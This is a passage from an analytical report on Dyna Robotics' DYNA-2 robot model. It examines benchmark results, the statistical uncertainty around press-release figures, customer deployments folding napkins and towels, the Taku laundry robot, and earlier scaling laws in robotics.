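| 100,000 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% | 47% |

The other 11 tasks improved a lot up to 100,000 hours and hardly at all after that. The lockbox contributed 6.4 points (90/14) of the final 8-point rise in the overall average. Removing the task with the biggest gain always lowers the average gain, but here it removes about four-fifths of the improvement.

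With ten attempts per task, luck could change the difference between two 11-task averages by up to about 13 points in either direction, so these results don't prove a plateau. The million-hour model could be 10 points better on those tasks, or somewhat worse. The rise from 19% to 47% across the whole series of models is well outside that range.

The million-hour model scored best on 9 of the 14 tasks. If the amount of video made no difference, a given model would do that well in only about one in 460 such 14-task comparisons, ignoring ties. The comparison with the 100,000-hour model matters more. If those two were equally good and the models trained on less video than either never scored best, the million-hour model would still win at least nine tasks about a fifth of the time.

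On the remaining five tasks, ten times as much video either made no difference or was followed by a lower score. Fetching a drink may be one of them, since its score stayed at 83%, although Dyna might have counted a tie as a win. The public summary doesn't identify the others. Knowing them would help a customer who wants a robot for a particular task, such as packing first-aid kits.

### The lockbox key

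On a physical robot, the model pretrained on a million hours of human video turned a key 90% of the time, while the models pretrained on up to 100,000 hours never did.

Assuming each model made ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0% to 31% for a model with no successes and 55% to almost 100% for a model with nine. Two equally good models would produce a split this extreme only about once in 8,000 comparisons. Even allowing for this being the largest gap among 14 tasks, the million-hour model was almost certainly better at turning the key.

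It is less certain that the extra video was responsible, because Dyna apparently trained only one model for each amount of data, and results can vary between training runs. Another hundred attempts with the same model would measure its success rate more precisely, but Dyna would have to repeat the training to find out whether a second million-hour model could also turn the key.

#### How gradual progress can look sudden

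A key either turns or it doesn't, so a pass-or-fail score can stay at zero while a robot gets steadily more precise. Suppose the tip of the key has to be within 1 millimetre of the right position, and the robot's errors follow a bell curve with a spread of σ millimetres both horizontally and vertically. The chance of being close enough is then

1 − e^(−1/(2σ²)).

The task may also have several steps that need this precision, such as gripping the key, lining it up and pushing it in. If there are three such steps, each equally likely to succeed and with independent errors, the chance of completing the task is the cube of the chance of completing one step.

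| Spread of the error, σ | Success at one precise step | Success at three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 3% | less than 0.01% |
| 2 mm | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 mm | 39% | 6% |
| 0.5 mm | 86% | 65% |

The error halves from each level to the next. If Dyna tested the three-step version ten times at each level, it would most likely see no successes at the first three levels and six or seven at the next. That is very similar to the lockbox results, even though the robot's precision improves steadily.

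This probably explains part of the jump, but precision must still have improved a lot. In the example, raising success from 6% to 90% requires cutting the error by about 60%. When Dyna tested its models on robot recordings before post-training, the largest model's mean squared error was only 6% lower than the second-largest's, which makes its typical error about 3% smaller. That figure is an average over other tasks, so precision with the key could have improved much more.

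Alternatively, the million-hour model may have learned a different behavior, such as backing off and trying again when the key misses the hole. A robot that gets the key in on 20% of its tries will succeed 89% of the time if it can try ten times.

Dyna could distinguish these explanations by measuring how far the key was from the hole when each robot first tried to insert it. If the distance shrank steadily with each larger model, pass-or-fail scoring would explain most of the jump. If the two largest models were equally far off on their first try, retrying would be a better explanation.

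### The bottle cap

The bottle-cap task used two five-fingered hands and only about 10 minutes of robot demonstrations, which would be about 30 examples if each took 20 seconds. The hands are also much more complicated to control than grippers. Describing the position of two six-joint arms takes 14 numbers with simple grippers and 52 with 20-joint hands.

Unlike the lockbox score, the bottle-cap score rose more than once, from 10% to 40% and then to 50%. A 50% success rate is impressive after so little training, but it's too low for the robot to be ready for work.

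The evidence for this improvement is weaker than for the lockbox. The smallest model succeeded once in ten attempts and the largest five times, but the confidence intervals for their success rates overlap considerably, at under 1% to 45% and 19% to 81%. The trend across all four models is more convincing, since a standard test shows that luck alone would produce one this strong about 2% of the time.

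Human video helped here, which is somewhat surprising because Dyna's pseudo-action labels describe the wrist and whether the hand is grasping, but not how much each finger bends. *EgoStudy* (2026) varied the amount and preparation of human video while keeping the robot data fixed. Adding more human video improved predictions of wrist motion more than those of finger motion.

However, much of opening a bottle doesn't depend on fine finger control. The robot has to reach for the bottle, hold it still, close the other hand on the cap and turn the wrist. Pretraining could help with all of this, leaving finger grip to be learned from the 10 minutes of demonstrations. Video prediction may also have taught the model something about how caps and fingers move together. A breakdown of the failures would help show whether finger control is the remaining problem, as it would be if the hands usually reached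 the cap but slipped.

Ma told the podcast Silicon Valley 101, in the interview that TMTPost published, that demonstrations with dexterous hands are usually slower than those with grippers. A customer would therefore also want to know how long each attempt took, which the bottle-cap score doesn't include.

### Correcting the numbers in circulation

In its press release, Dyna Robotics emphasised a different result, claiming that success in "high-precision manufacturing tasks" rose from 20% to 80–90% with more pretraining and no change in the post-training data. According to topicqueue, this figure comes from one manufacturing task, so the plural "tasks" is misleading. The average over the 14 tasks also started at 20% but reached only 53%.

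It is unclear which task the figure describes. It doesn't match the results for the lockbox (0% to 90%), the bottle cap (10% to 50%) or the drink (58% to 83%). A range is also an odd way to report one model's score on one task. Dyna may have tested the model more than once, or combined the results of its two largest models.

News coverage made the figure sound more general. IT之家's *机器人 AI 模型 DYNA-2 登场* (2026) ("Robot AI model DYNA-2 arrives") put a task success rate of up to 90% in its headline and linked it to manufacturing only later in the article. Electronics For You's *humanoid robots learn physical skills from human videos* omitted the lower end of the range and reported a rise from about 20% to 90%.

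Two smaller figures in the release also differ from accounts of the technical report:

- **Number of tasks.** The release has 15 benchmark tasks, while both topicqueue and the public summary have 14. Dyna may have included a task in the release that it left out of the average, but the scores in the table above are for 14.
- **Bottle-cap training data.** The release has 13 minutes, while topicqueue found that the report has roughly 10. This hardly matters in practice, because either amount is a tiny fraction of the 10 hours that Dyna allowed. The more important omission is the success rate: the release mentions that the hands could open a bottle, but not that they failed half the time.

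Dyna also wrote that, aggregated over its tasks, policies with more human data "consistently performed better". The average score rose with each increase in human data, but not every task's score did. Electronics For You reported that the models "performed more consistently", which is a claim about reliability, and Dyna published no measure of that.

### Following instructions

Dyna reported that training the model to predict video alongside actions, called video co-training, improved scores by 133% on tasks where the robot must move differently depending on the user's command. The release doesn't include the starting or final scores.

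An increase of 133% multiplies a score by 2.33, so if the maximum is 100%, the starting score was at most 43%. The increase could be a rise from 30% to 70%, after which the robot would usually do as it was told, or from 6% to 14%, after which it would still usually fail.

The baseline is also unclear. Dyna listed the result among its comparisons with DYNA-1 but credited it to the video co-training, for which the natural baseline would be a version of DYNA-2 that learned only actions. If Dyna instead used DYNA-1 as the baseline, the change in model type could account for some of the gain.

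Video prediction should help DYNA-2 follow instructions. A policy trained on only a few hours of robot data can often guess the right movement from the scene without using the text. If nearly every demonstration with a fridge ends with the robot taking out a cola, training does little to teach the model the word "lemonade". Video prediction can teach it the word, because a clip's description helps the model predict which object will move.

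DYNA-2's design probably makes this benefit larger. Instructions reach its action part only through the video part, so a model trained without video prediction can learn what the words mean only from errors in its movements. A model whose action part receives the text directly might gain less from video training.

A clear test would keep the scene the same and change only the command. With three drinks in a fridge, a robot that ignored the command and picked at random would be right a third of the time. Dyna would need to report that chance level alongside its scores, since 43% would be hardly better than guessing among three drinks but much better than guessing among ten.

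### Recovering from disturbances

Dyna's press release also claims that DYNA-2 can recover without human help when something disturbs the robot during a task, such as chopping food or clearing a workspace. The baseline, a vision-language-action model, reportedly "failed in a single loop" and needed a person to intervene. Judging from the context, the baseline was probably DYNA-1, trained for the same number of steps on the same data.

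Recovery is useful to test because small mistakes tend to grow in imitation learning. If someone moves a piece of food during chopping, the robot has to detect the change, move the knife and continue. A model trained on more examples of how objects move might do this better, even if none of its robot demonstrations included that disturbance.

But the release doesn't give the number of trials or either model's recovery rate, so one successful recovery and one failure would be enough to support its wording. It also doesn't describe the disturbances, and a 2-centimetre push is much easier to recover from than losing the food altogether.

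A proper comparison would subject both models to the same disturbances, such as moving the food 5 centimetres just before the knife comes down, and count how often each finishes the task. It would also include undisturbed attempts, because a model that usually fails anyway will usually fail after a push too. *Open-HumanWAM* similarly measures real robots' success separately in conditions like those in their training and in unfamiliar ones. Dyna's 14-task average doesn't make that distinction, so a model could raise it by getting better at familiar set-ups while remaining just as easy to disrupt.

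## How does DYNA-2 compare with DYNA-1, and what does the 87% figure measure?

DYNA-2 did better than DYNA-1 in both of the main comparisons Dyna published. In a customer deployment that was new to both models, 87% of DYNA-2's results met the customer's standard for finished work, compared with 46% for DYNA-1. In a more controlled test on seven tasks, an early version of DYNA-2 succeeded 1.55 times as often as DYNA-1. The controlled test is evidence for the new type of model, not for the million hours of human video, and the same is probably true of the customer test.

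### DYNA-1's record

DYNA-1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a pair of stationary arms. Dyna launched it in April 2025 with a 24-hour run of folding cloth napkins. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, described the job as taking a napkin from a stack, folding it four times and placing it in a bin. The first step is hard because the arms sometimes pull up several napkins at once and have to recover.

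Dyna Robotics (2025) reported a 99.4% success rate with no human help, at 60% of a person's speed. The reported number of napkins folded ranges from more than 700, in SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model for powering robots* (2025), to more than 850, in Pierce's article. At 850, the robot would have finished a napkin every 102 seconds and failed about five times. If that is 60% of a person's speed, a person needs about a minute per napkin, which seems slow for four folds.

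Dyna trained DYNA-1 partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from feedback. A second model, called a *reward model*, provided the feedback by scoring the attempts. Dyna says this also helped DYNA-1 find ways to recover from its errors.

A success rate doesn't show how many tries each step took. In February 2026, heise reported that Dyna's robot often reached into a laundry basket up to five times before it caught a corner of the cloth, which it then folded into a perfect rectangle.

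According to gmagazine, Dyna compared DYNA-2 with a version of DYNA-1 built on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that processes images and text and has about 4 billion parameters. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL-4B in October 2025, so the DYNA-1 that folded napkins in April 2025 can't have been built on it. The 99.4% figure and the DYNA-1 results below therefore come from different models with the same name.

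### A towel that is folded but crooked

Suppose a hotel wants the edges of its folded towels to line up within a centimetre. A robot folds and stacks all 100 towels it is given, but only 46 meet that standard. Its task success rate is 100%, and its quality pass rate is 46%.

Those 54 failures in 100 match DYNA-1's rate at the new location. DYNA-2 would leave 13 bad towels per 100, about a quarter as many. Dyna Robotics reported a 99.9% task success rate for both models in its press release, so there is no difference between them on that measure.

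The difference in pass rates matters because a worker has to refold the towels that fail. In a made-up example, a worker takes 15 seconds to fold a towel and 3 seconds to check one, so folding 1,000 towels by hand takes 250 minutes. With a robot, the worker spends 50 minutes checking the towels, plus 135 minutes refolding if 54% fail or about 33 minutes if 13% fail. The robot with the 46% pass rate therefore saves about a quarter of the labour, and the one with the 87% pass rate saves about two-thirds. At 87%, checking takes longer than refolding, so the largest remaining saving would come from making the robot reliable enough that the worker could stop checking every towel.

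A pass rate also depends on how strict the standard is. Many more of the same 100 towels would pass if the hotel allowed 3 centimetres. Neither the release nor gmagazine's summary describes the customer's criteria or identifies the task, although folding is a reasonable guess given Dyna's existing business.

### The customer-site test

Both models received the same amount of post-training, and both passed nearly 100% of the time at Dyna's own premises. At the customer's site, DYNA-1's pass rate fell by about 54 percentage points and DYNA-2's by about 13. The in-house test was too easy to reveal a large difference between them. A customer's towels, table height and lighting may differ from those in Dyna's training data. In a May 2026 post that Dyna Robotics shared on X, York Yang called it a "massive misconception" that deployment is easy once a model is smart enough in the lab.

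DYNA-1's 46% score is surprisingly low given what Dyna had said about it. Lindon Gao, quoted in The Robot Report's *Dyna Robotics closes $120M funding round to scale robotics foundation model* (2025), said that in new environments the company's robot "simply works out of the box, with no additional data". That may have been true of task success, but a robot that fails the customer's standard more than half the time isn't ready to work unsupervised. The 46% comes from a location where DYNA-1 had no training, so it doesn't describe the quality of the robot's work at established customers' sites, where Dyna can collect data and retrain the model.

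On-site operators who had not helped develop the models graded the results. This is better than having Dyna's engineers grade their own work, but topicqueue reported that Dyna chose the evaluators for its comparison with DYNA-1. It is unclear whether the operators worked for the customer or knew which model had produced each result. An operator who expects the new model to be better may be more forgiving of a slightly crooked edge. Dyna could prevent this by mixing the two models' finished towels and having someone grade them blind.

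The comparison also omits speed. A robot can often fold more neatly by moving more slowly, so a fair test would include the number of acceptable towels each model produced per hour. Dyna Robotics claims "production-level speeds" for DYNA-2 at new sites but gives no figure.

### How certain is the 41-point gap?

The release describes "a zero-shot customer deployment", in the singular, while gmagazine refers to customer sites. Neither gives the number of sites, tasks or trials, so the uncertainty has to come from assumptions. If each model had *n* independent trials, the usual 95% margin on the gap is

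1.96 × √[(0.87 × 0.13 + 0.46 × 0.54) / *n*].

| Trials per model | Margin | Plausible range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±30 points | 11 to 71 points |
| 30 | ±22 points | 19 to 63 points |
| 50 | ±17 points | 24 to 58 points |
| 200 | ±8 points | 33 to 49 points |

DYNA-2 comes out ahead in every row, but with 15 trials the true gap could be small.

DYNA-1's 46% could not come from 15 trials, since seven passes would round to 47%. If both models had the same number of trials and Dyna rounded normally, the smallest number that produces both figures is 39, with 34 passes for DYNA-2 and 18 for DYNA-1. The margin of error on the difference would then be 19 points. This reasoning fails if the figures are averages over several sites or tasks.

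A bigger problem is that trials at one site aren't independent. Suppose the customer's table is lower than Dyna's, and DYNA-1 gets the height wrong in a way that skews every fold. Fifty crooked towels would then all have the same cause. At the next customer, with a higher table, DYNA-1 might fold well.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent trials the data are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

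where *m* is the number of trials at each site and ρ measures how alike results from the same site are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, 50 trials at one site are worth only about 8 independent ones, and the margin grows from 17 points to about 40. Ten trials at each of five sites are worth about 26, for a margin of 23 points. This is somewhat pessimistic, because a difficulty that hurts both models equally cancels out of the gap. Even so, Dyna would learn more about the next customer from visiting extra sites than from folding extra towels at the same one.

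If Dyna tested at only one site, the result is reasonable evidence that DYNA-2 was better there, but weak evidence for the release's claim of production-level quality "across new deployment sites".

### The seven-task comparison

Dyna's other comparison was better controlled. According to gmagazine, DYNA-1 and the early DYNA-2 had the same pretraining data, post-training data and training settings. Dyna took three *checkpoints* of each model (copies saved at different points in pretraining) and tested them on seven tasks. With all the results pooled, DYNA-2's success rate was 1.55 times DYNA-1's, and its "grade", presumably a score for how well the robot did each task, was 1.12 times as high.

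Testing three checkpoints makes the result less likely to depend on a single lucky one. But if all three came from the same training run, any luck that affected the whole run would affect all of them.

The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. DYNA-2 can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so DYNA-1's rate was at most 65%. The improvement could be from 60% to 93%, which might make an unusable robot useful, or from 20% to 31%, which wouldn't. Pooling can also hide differences between tasks, as in Dyna's 14-task benchmark, where the lockbox accounted for most of the last gain.

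Dyna also compared the models head to head, matching them by task and training checkpoint. DYNA-2 won 65% of these comparisons, DYNA-1 won 29% and 6% were ties. Seven tasks and three checkpoints make 21 pairings, but 13 wins out of 21 would be 62% and 14 would be 67%, so the percentages must come from a different number of results. Dyna may have compared individual attempts or left out some pairings.

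The smallest number of comparisons that fits the reported results is 17, with 11 wins, 5 losses and 1 tie. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. If Dyna made 100 comparisons with the same proportions, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

### Does "1.55 times" describe success or quality?

The press release gives 1.55 as the ratio between the two models' "customer-quality pass rates" and reports that both had a task success rate of 99.9%. gmagazine gives 1.55 as the ratio between their success rates over the seven tasks. If both accounts use "success" to mean completing the task, they contradict each other, because the ratio between two success rates of 99.9% is 1.

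The simplest explanation is that "success" in the seven-task test meant reaching a quality standard. The modest improvement in grade is consistent with this, because a small rise in average quality can lift many results above a pass mark. Suppose grades run from 0 to 10, a result needs an 8 to pass, and grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Raising the average by 12%, from 7 to 7.84, would increase the pass rate from 31% to 47%, or about 1.5 times.

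The 99.9% may come from a different test. A model that fails once needs at least 667 attempts for its success rate to round to 99.9%. Spread over seven tasks and three checkpoints, that would be about 32 attempts per model for each combination of task and checkpoint. A long in-house run of one familiar task, such as folding towels, seems a more likely source.

The 1.55 doesn't come from the customer-site result either, since 87 divided by 46 is about 1.89. It also can't describe the in-house tests in which both models passed nearly every time. The seven tasks were probably harder than the customer's job, or the models had less training on them. Dyna's release puts the 1.55, the 99.9% and the customer-site result in one bullet point, which makes them look like parts of a single experiment.

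### Is the result a lower bound?

Dyna considers the seven-task result a lower bound on the advantage of a world-action model (WAM), because it had tuned its training settings for DYNA-1, a VLA. One of these settings is the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each batch of examples. A good rate for a VLA may be too high or too low for a model that generates video, so Dyna could presumably find better settings for DYNA-2.

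That reasoning is sound, but it covers only one source of unfairness, and others could favour DYNA-2. The release mentions "matched training steps", but a training step on video usually takes more computation than one on actions alone, because the model also has to predict many video tokens. DYNA-2 may also be larger than DYNA-1. If both models had been trained with the same amount of computation instead of the same number of steps, the gap might have been smaller.

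The settings may not have suited DYNA-1 perfectly either. gmagazine doesn't identify the shared pretraining data, but if it was human video with pseudo-action labels, Dyna may have pretrained its VLA on a kind of data that the model's usual settings weren't designed for.

Chance also affects the measured ratio. Suppose each model made 105 attempts, five for every combination of task and checkpoint, and DYNA-1 succeeded on 40% of them and DYNA-2 on 62%. The ratio would be 1.55, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.1. Dyna's argument gives a reason to expect a better-tuned DYNA-2 to do better, but it doesn't show that the true ratio is at least 1.55.

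### Did the new model or the new data make the difference?

Both models had the same pretraining data in the seven-task test, so DYNA-2's advantage comes from the change in model type rather than from more human video. That change includes whatever carried over from the image-and-text model or video generator each one started from.

The early version of DYNA-2 may not have used the million hours of human video. If the shared data was the robot data Dyna normally used for DYNA-1, this version would be an exception to the claim that DYNA-2 used no robot data in pretraining.

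It is less clear which version of DYNA-2 went to the customer. The release describes all its comparisons with DYNA-1 as matched in training steps and datasets, which suggests that the customer received an early DYNA-2, or at least that DYNA-1 had equivalent training. gmagazine confirms only that the post-training budgets were identical. If the pretraining data also matched, the 41-point gap reflects the type of model, although the data could have helped both models. If Dyna instead sent the full million-hour DYNA-2 and an ordinary DYNA-1, both the model and the data differed, and the test can't separate their effects. Either way, the 87% doesn't show that a million hours of human video improved quality at customer sites.

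It is plausible that the new type of model has an advantage, since Ye and colleagues also found that DreamZero generalised better than VLAs to new tasks and environments. But Mishra and colleagues' tests with recombined tasks showed that this advantage isn't guaranteed.

Dyna could separate the effect of model type from the effect of more data by training both types of model on 1,000 hours and on a million hours of human video, then sending all four to several new customers. The data ladder already provides part of this comparison, but its physical tests didn't measure whether a customer would accept the finished work.

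## What work do Dyna's robots do for customers today?

Dyna's robots mostly fold napkins and towels. Its publicly known customers include the dumpling restaurant chain Din Tai Fung, the hotel chain Best Western and Monster Laundry, a laundromat in Sacramento, California. The Monster Laundry robot ran DYNA-1, but it isn't clear from reports which model the robots at the other two ran. Dyna has clearly tied only one deployment to DYNA-2. It was for a customer Dyna hasn't named, and 87% of the results met that customer's quality standard.

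### Restaurants and hotels

Faisal reported that Dyna's robots began rolling out at Din Tai Fung in August 2026, after folding nearly 1,600 napkins a day. The same machines fold towels for Best Western, but the number of towels is not public.

The company has admitted that its early runs went badly. In one 18-hour shift, it folded about 480 napkins against a target of 1,500. That is one every 135 seconds, slower than the roughly 102 seconds in DYNA-1's launch demonstration, and the target required one every 43 seconds. Later runs met the target. If a single robot folded the 1,600 napkins a day, it averaged at most 54 seconds per napkin, though each robot could have been much slower if several shared the work.

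DYNA-2 may not be responsible for this improvement. Dyna announced the model in the month the rollout began, but the robots had reached 1,600 napkins a day before the rollout. The improvement may have come from DYNA-1, better hardware or a change in how Dyna presented the napkins to the robot.

### Monster Laundry

A Dyna robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months at Monster Laundry, according to Aigazine. The laundromat is self-service, so the 10 customers the robot folded for were presumably businesses that send their towels there.

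The total is about 2,200 towels a day, which is one every 39 seconds if the robot never stopped, or one every 19 seconds if it worked 12 hours a day. That is much faster than 102 seconds for a napkin. Many of the towels may have been small ones that need only a fold or two, or the count may include more than one pair of arms.

Aigazine also reported that the robot saved hundreds of staff hours, which is plausible. A person who takes 15 seconds per towel would need about 830 hours to fold 200,000, which is between one and two full-time employees' work over three months. However, staff would still spend some of that time bringing towels to the robot, checking its work and taking the stacks away.

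Cents, a laundry software company that has no partnership with Dyna, confirms that Dyna installed a folding robot at a Sacramento laundromat. It considers Dyna probably the furthest along in commercial laundry. The towel count, however, probably comes from Dyna or its customer.

### Taku

Around 1 October 2026, Dyna unveiled Taku, a mobile robot with two arms. Dyna's folding stations stay in one place, so someone has to bring them the laundry. Taku has four steerable wheels and a body that folds, so it can reach into a dryer or crouch to fill a low shelf, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing the newsletter The Rundown Robotics.

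Dyna demonstrated Taku in an hour-long laundry video. According to TMTPost, the robot loads dirty laundry into a washing machine, operates the controls, moves the wet laundry to a dryer, then folds the dry laundry and puts it on a shelf. Dyna says the robot also sorts the folded stacks by size.

Each stage needs different skills. Loading a washer takes little precision because it hardly matters how a towel lands in the drum, though a towel left hanging over the edge can stop the door from closing, and one wrong button can ruin the load. Wet towels are heavy and tangle together. Folding requires the most precision, and shelving requires the robot to carry a stack across the room while keeping it neat.

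A job this long gives the robot many chances to fail. Suppose it has to make 200 grasps, each with a 99% chance of success. If one failure ended the job, the robot would finish 13% of the time. If it could retry each failed grasp once, with the same chance of success, it would finish 98% of the time. Dyna says Taku retries failed grasps without help, which is probably essential for a demonstration of this length. The real benefit would be smaller than in this example, because whatever made the first grasp fail, such as a towel caught in the door seal, may still be there.

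#### DYNA-2.1 and switching tasks

Taku runs DYNA-2.1, which Dyna calls a "full-stack physical agent". *Media Monitor* reports that the system tracks the changing workload in the room and can pause folding when a dryer finishes.

This could matter a lot to a laundry. In a made-up example, a dryer takes 40 minutes per load and the robot folds in batches of 20 minutes. If the robot always finishes its batch before emptying the dryer, the dryer sits idle for 10 minutes on average after each load and dries between nine and ten loads in an eight-hour day. If the robot stopped folding as soon as the dryer finished, the dryer could do nearly 12.

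The DYNA-2 policy works from camera images, joint readings and an instruction. A camera pointed at a folding table can't show that a dryer across the room has stopped, so DYNA-2.1 must detect this another way, perhaps from a timer, a sound or a regular look around. It also has to keep track of the towel it left half-folded. Dyna may have used a separate program to choose the next job and send the policy a new instruction, such as "empty the dryer", or it may have trained one model to choose jobs and carry them out. The public accounts of Taku don't show which approach it used.

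#### What reporters saw

Most coverage of Taku relays what Dyna says about it. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) credits the company for both the list of tasks (loading washers, folding towels, chopping vegetables and stocking shelves) and the claim that hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use the technology. Woo's *AI Robot Taku* (2026) more carefully says they use "related robotic technology", which could mean the older folding stations. Neither report names a customer that uses Taku.

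Dyna says the hour-long demonstration was autonomous and uncut. A continuous hour is much better evidence than a montage of successful grasps, because the company can't edit out the failures. But Dyna could have recorded many attempts and published the best one. Viewers also can't tell from a video whether someone is steering the robot from another room, which is a real possibility with laundry robots. A home robot called Neo attempts laundry and other chores while a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*, Popular Science).

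Reporters who watched Dyna's robots had mixed impressions. heise online's *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself* described one at the CES trade show in January 2026 as working "slowly and deliberately", and its reporter saw the robot miss the cloth several times. Chen Qian, who interviewed Jason Ma in October for the podcast Silicon Valley 101, thought the movements in a more recent demonstration were fairly smooth. The two were probably watching different robots and models. Neither measured how many acceptable items the robot produced per hour, which a laundry would want to know.

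### Why deployments fail, according to Ma

In the Silicon Valley 101 interview, which TMTPost published, Ma said robots without legs or fingered hands can already do plenty of useful work. He thinks deployments fail because the system as a whole isn't good enough.

Part of that system is *observability*, the ability to find out afterwards what a machine was doing and why. Ma wants to know what the model and the robot did each day, and whether programs on the robot's computer were competing for resources. Suppose a hotel's robot starts dropping towels. A new version of the model may have learned a worse grasp, a gripper pad may have worn smooth, or an overloaded computer may be sending each movement a fraction of a second late. All three would look the same to the hotel's staff. Only the first calls for retraining, and without records Dyna could spend weeks trying to improve a model that was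 working properly.

A Dyna job advert supports Ma's account. In the copy on jobr.pro, the company seeks someone who can travel to customers at short notice, preferably with experience of building monitoring tools. Another copy lists duties such as setting up sites, preparing the servers that run the model, dealing with the customer's IT department and taking charge when something breaks. The duties also include turning "tribal knowledge" into written procedures, which suggests that much of what Dyna knew about running a site had not yet been written down.

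This seems to conflict with Dyna's marketing. Lindon Gao told PlanetLaundry, a trade magazine, that the company was making automation "plug-and-play" and that laundries wouldn't need "a full engineering team". The second claim may be true, but only because Dyna provides the engineers. Dyna can manage that with a few dozen robots, but it would get expensive with the tens of thousands that Ma says the company is planning for, unless each robot needs far less attention.

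Ma considers hardware as important as the model and data. He said that even a very capable model can do only simple grasping with a small five-joint arm. York Yang divides the industry into companies that build only the robot's "brain" (such as Physical Intelligence), only its body, or both. Dyna builds both, so it can change a robot's body when problems arise in training or at customers' sites.

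Taku's human-like upper body should help skills transfer from video of people, but Dyna has no plans yet to deploy fingered hands, which Ma considers too immature for customers. Its wheels make it more stable than legs would, but it can't climb stairs. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American prefers this kind of body because a legged humanoid falls over when it loses power.

Both Ma and that roboticist compare robots with self-driving cars. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but the roboticist couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Ma thinks robotics is starting with better technology but will still need a long period of improvement in the real world. The comparison may be too pessimistic for towel folding, because a crooked towel is much less serious than a car crash and a laundry can use a robot that makes some mistakes. The comparison fits better for a robot that chops vegetables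 beside kitchen staff.

### How Dyna compares with its rivals

Folding towels is still difficult for robots. DeGeurin wrote in December 2026 that several companies had tried for years, but their machines were mostly too slow or too sloppy to be useful. His main example of progress is Gobano Robotics, a French start-up whose robot spent an 18-hour shift at an industrial laundry picking white towels from a heap and folding them. Gobano claims a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's throughput.

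| Robot | Job | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna, with DYNA-1 (2025) | Napkins, 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% | Monthly fee, not public |
| Gobano (2026) | Towels, 18 hours | 99.5% | 68% | Not public |
| Weave Isaac 1 (2026) | Laundry and beds at home | Not public | Not public | $8,000 |

The first two rows look similar, but they don't show that Gobano is ahead, because the companies chose their own tasks, definitions of success and the people they compared their robots with. Dyna's figures are also from 2025, and it hasn't published an equivalent speed for DYNA-2.

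A robot that folds at 68% of human speed can still get more done in a day than a person, because it can work longer hours. In 18 hours it does about 12 hours of human work, or one and a half ordinary shifts. This only helps a laundry with enough towels to keep the robot busy all night. A restaurant that needs 500 napkins a day would gain little from a robot that can fold 1,600.

Weave sells its Isaac 1 to households for $8,000, according to New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*. Spread over three years, that is about $220 a month before repairs. DeGeurin notes that home robots from Weave and LG are still for early adopters, so the Isaac 1 isn't a realistic alternative for a hotel that needs a machine to work every day.

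Reliability is a bigger obstacle than price for harder jobs. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, from the newsletter itcanthink, estimates that most useful real-world work requires a success rate of at least 97% to 99.9%. Napkin folding has reached that range, but Epoch AI concluded in a 2026 review that robots weren't yet reliable enough at household and complex industrial tasks for widespread commercial use, however they were trained. Taku's full laundry routine is closer to these harder tasks because it combines folding with moving around a room and operating several machines.

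### How customers get DYNA-2

Customers get DYNA-2 as part of a robot that Dyna supplies and supports. Faisal reports that Dyna charges a monthly fee per robot that covers hardware, maintenance and model updates. Other developers can't download the weights, and Dyna offers no public interface for running the model on their own robots.

This arrangement reduces customers' risk of buying a machine that soon becomes outdated. It also makes them dependent on Dyna, because they can't move the model to another company's arms if the price rises or the service gets worse.

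Dyna expects to have hundreds of robots in use by the first half of 2027, in logistics companies, factories and data centres as well as hotels and restaurants. It has not published its revenue, and there is no public count of its robots working today.

According to Woo, Dyna answered concerns about robots replacing people by saying that its robots would take over repetitive tasks so that employees could focus on other work. It also said that robots could now do laundry, food preparation and shelf stocking on their own, and that it expected service businesses to change how they manage their workforces. Dyna's customers will decide whether employees get other work or fewer hours, and a customer that pays a monthly fee for each robot has an obvious reason to cut hours.

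## Is this the first scaling law in robotics, and do other groups find the same?

DYNA-2's scaling law is not the first in robotics, or even the first from human video. NVIDIA published one in February 2026, six months before Dyna's announcement, and reported matching gains on physical robots. Dyna appears to be the first to test a robot model pretrained on a million hours of first-person video, and the first to fit a scaling law to how well models trained without robot data predict robot recordings. Several other groups also find that more human video improves robot performance, although some of their results suggest that the gains will slow.

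### Earlier scaling laws for robots

In the full headline of its press release, Dyna Robotics claims the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". The restriction to human data matters because a scaling law in robotics had already been reported nearly two years earlier.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 tests on real robots. The researchers varied the number of places and objects in the training data and found that performance in new places with new objects roughly followed a power law in both numbers. They used this result to plan data collection, and four people gathered enough demonstrations in one afternoon for about 90% success on two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. Dyna's formulas haven't yet passed a practical test like that.

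Other researchers have scaled things besides demonstrations, such as the number of robot bodies. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies to study how the number of training bodies affects performance on new ones.

The closest match to Dyna's formula is in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a post from November 2025. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, up to 270,000 hours, and then post-trained them on 16 sets of tasks. It fitted the error on a task with

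*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α,

where *D* is the number of recorded movements in pretraining and *D*c and α are fitted numbers. This is a power law with no error floor, just like Dyna's.

### From human data alone

GEN-0 is a borderline case. Much of Generalist's data comes from "data hands", wearable pincers that record movements and images while people do manual tasks, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. But the company also collects data with robots, so Dyna can fairly exclude GEN-0 from a claim about human data alone.

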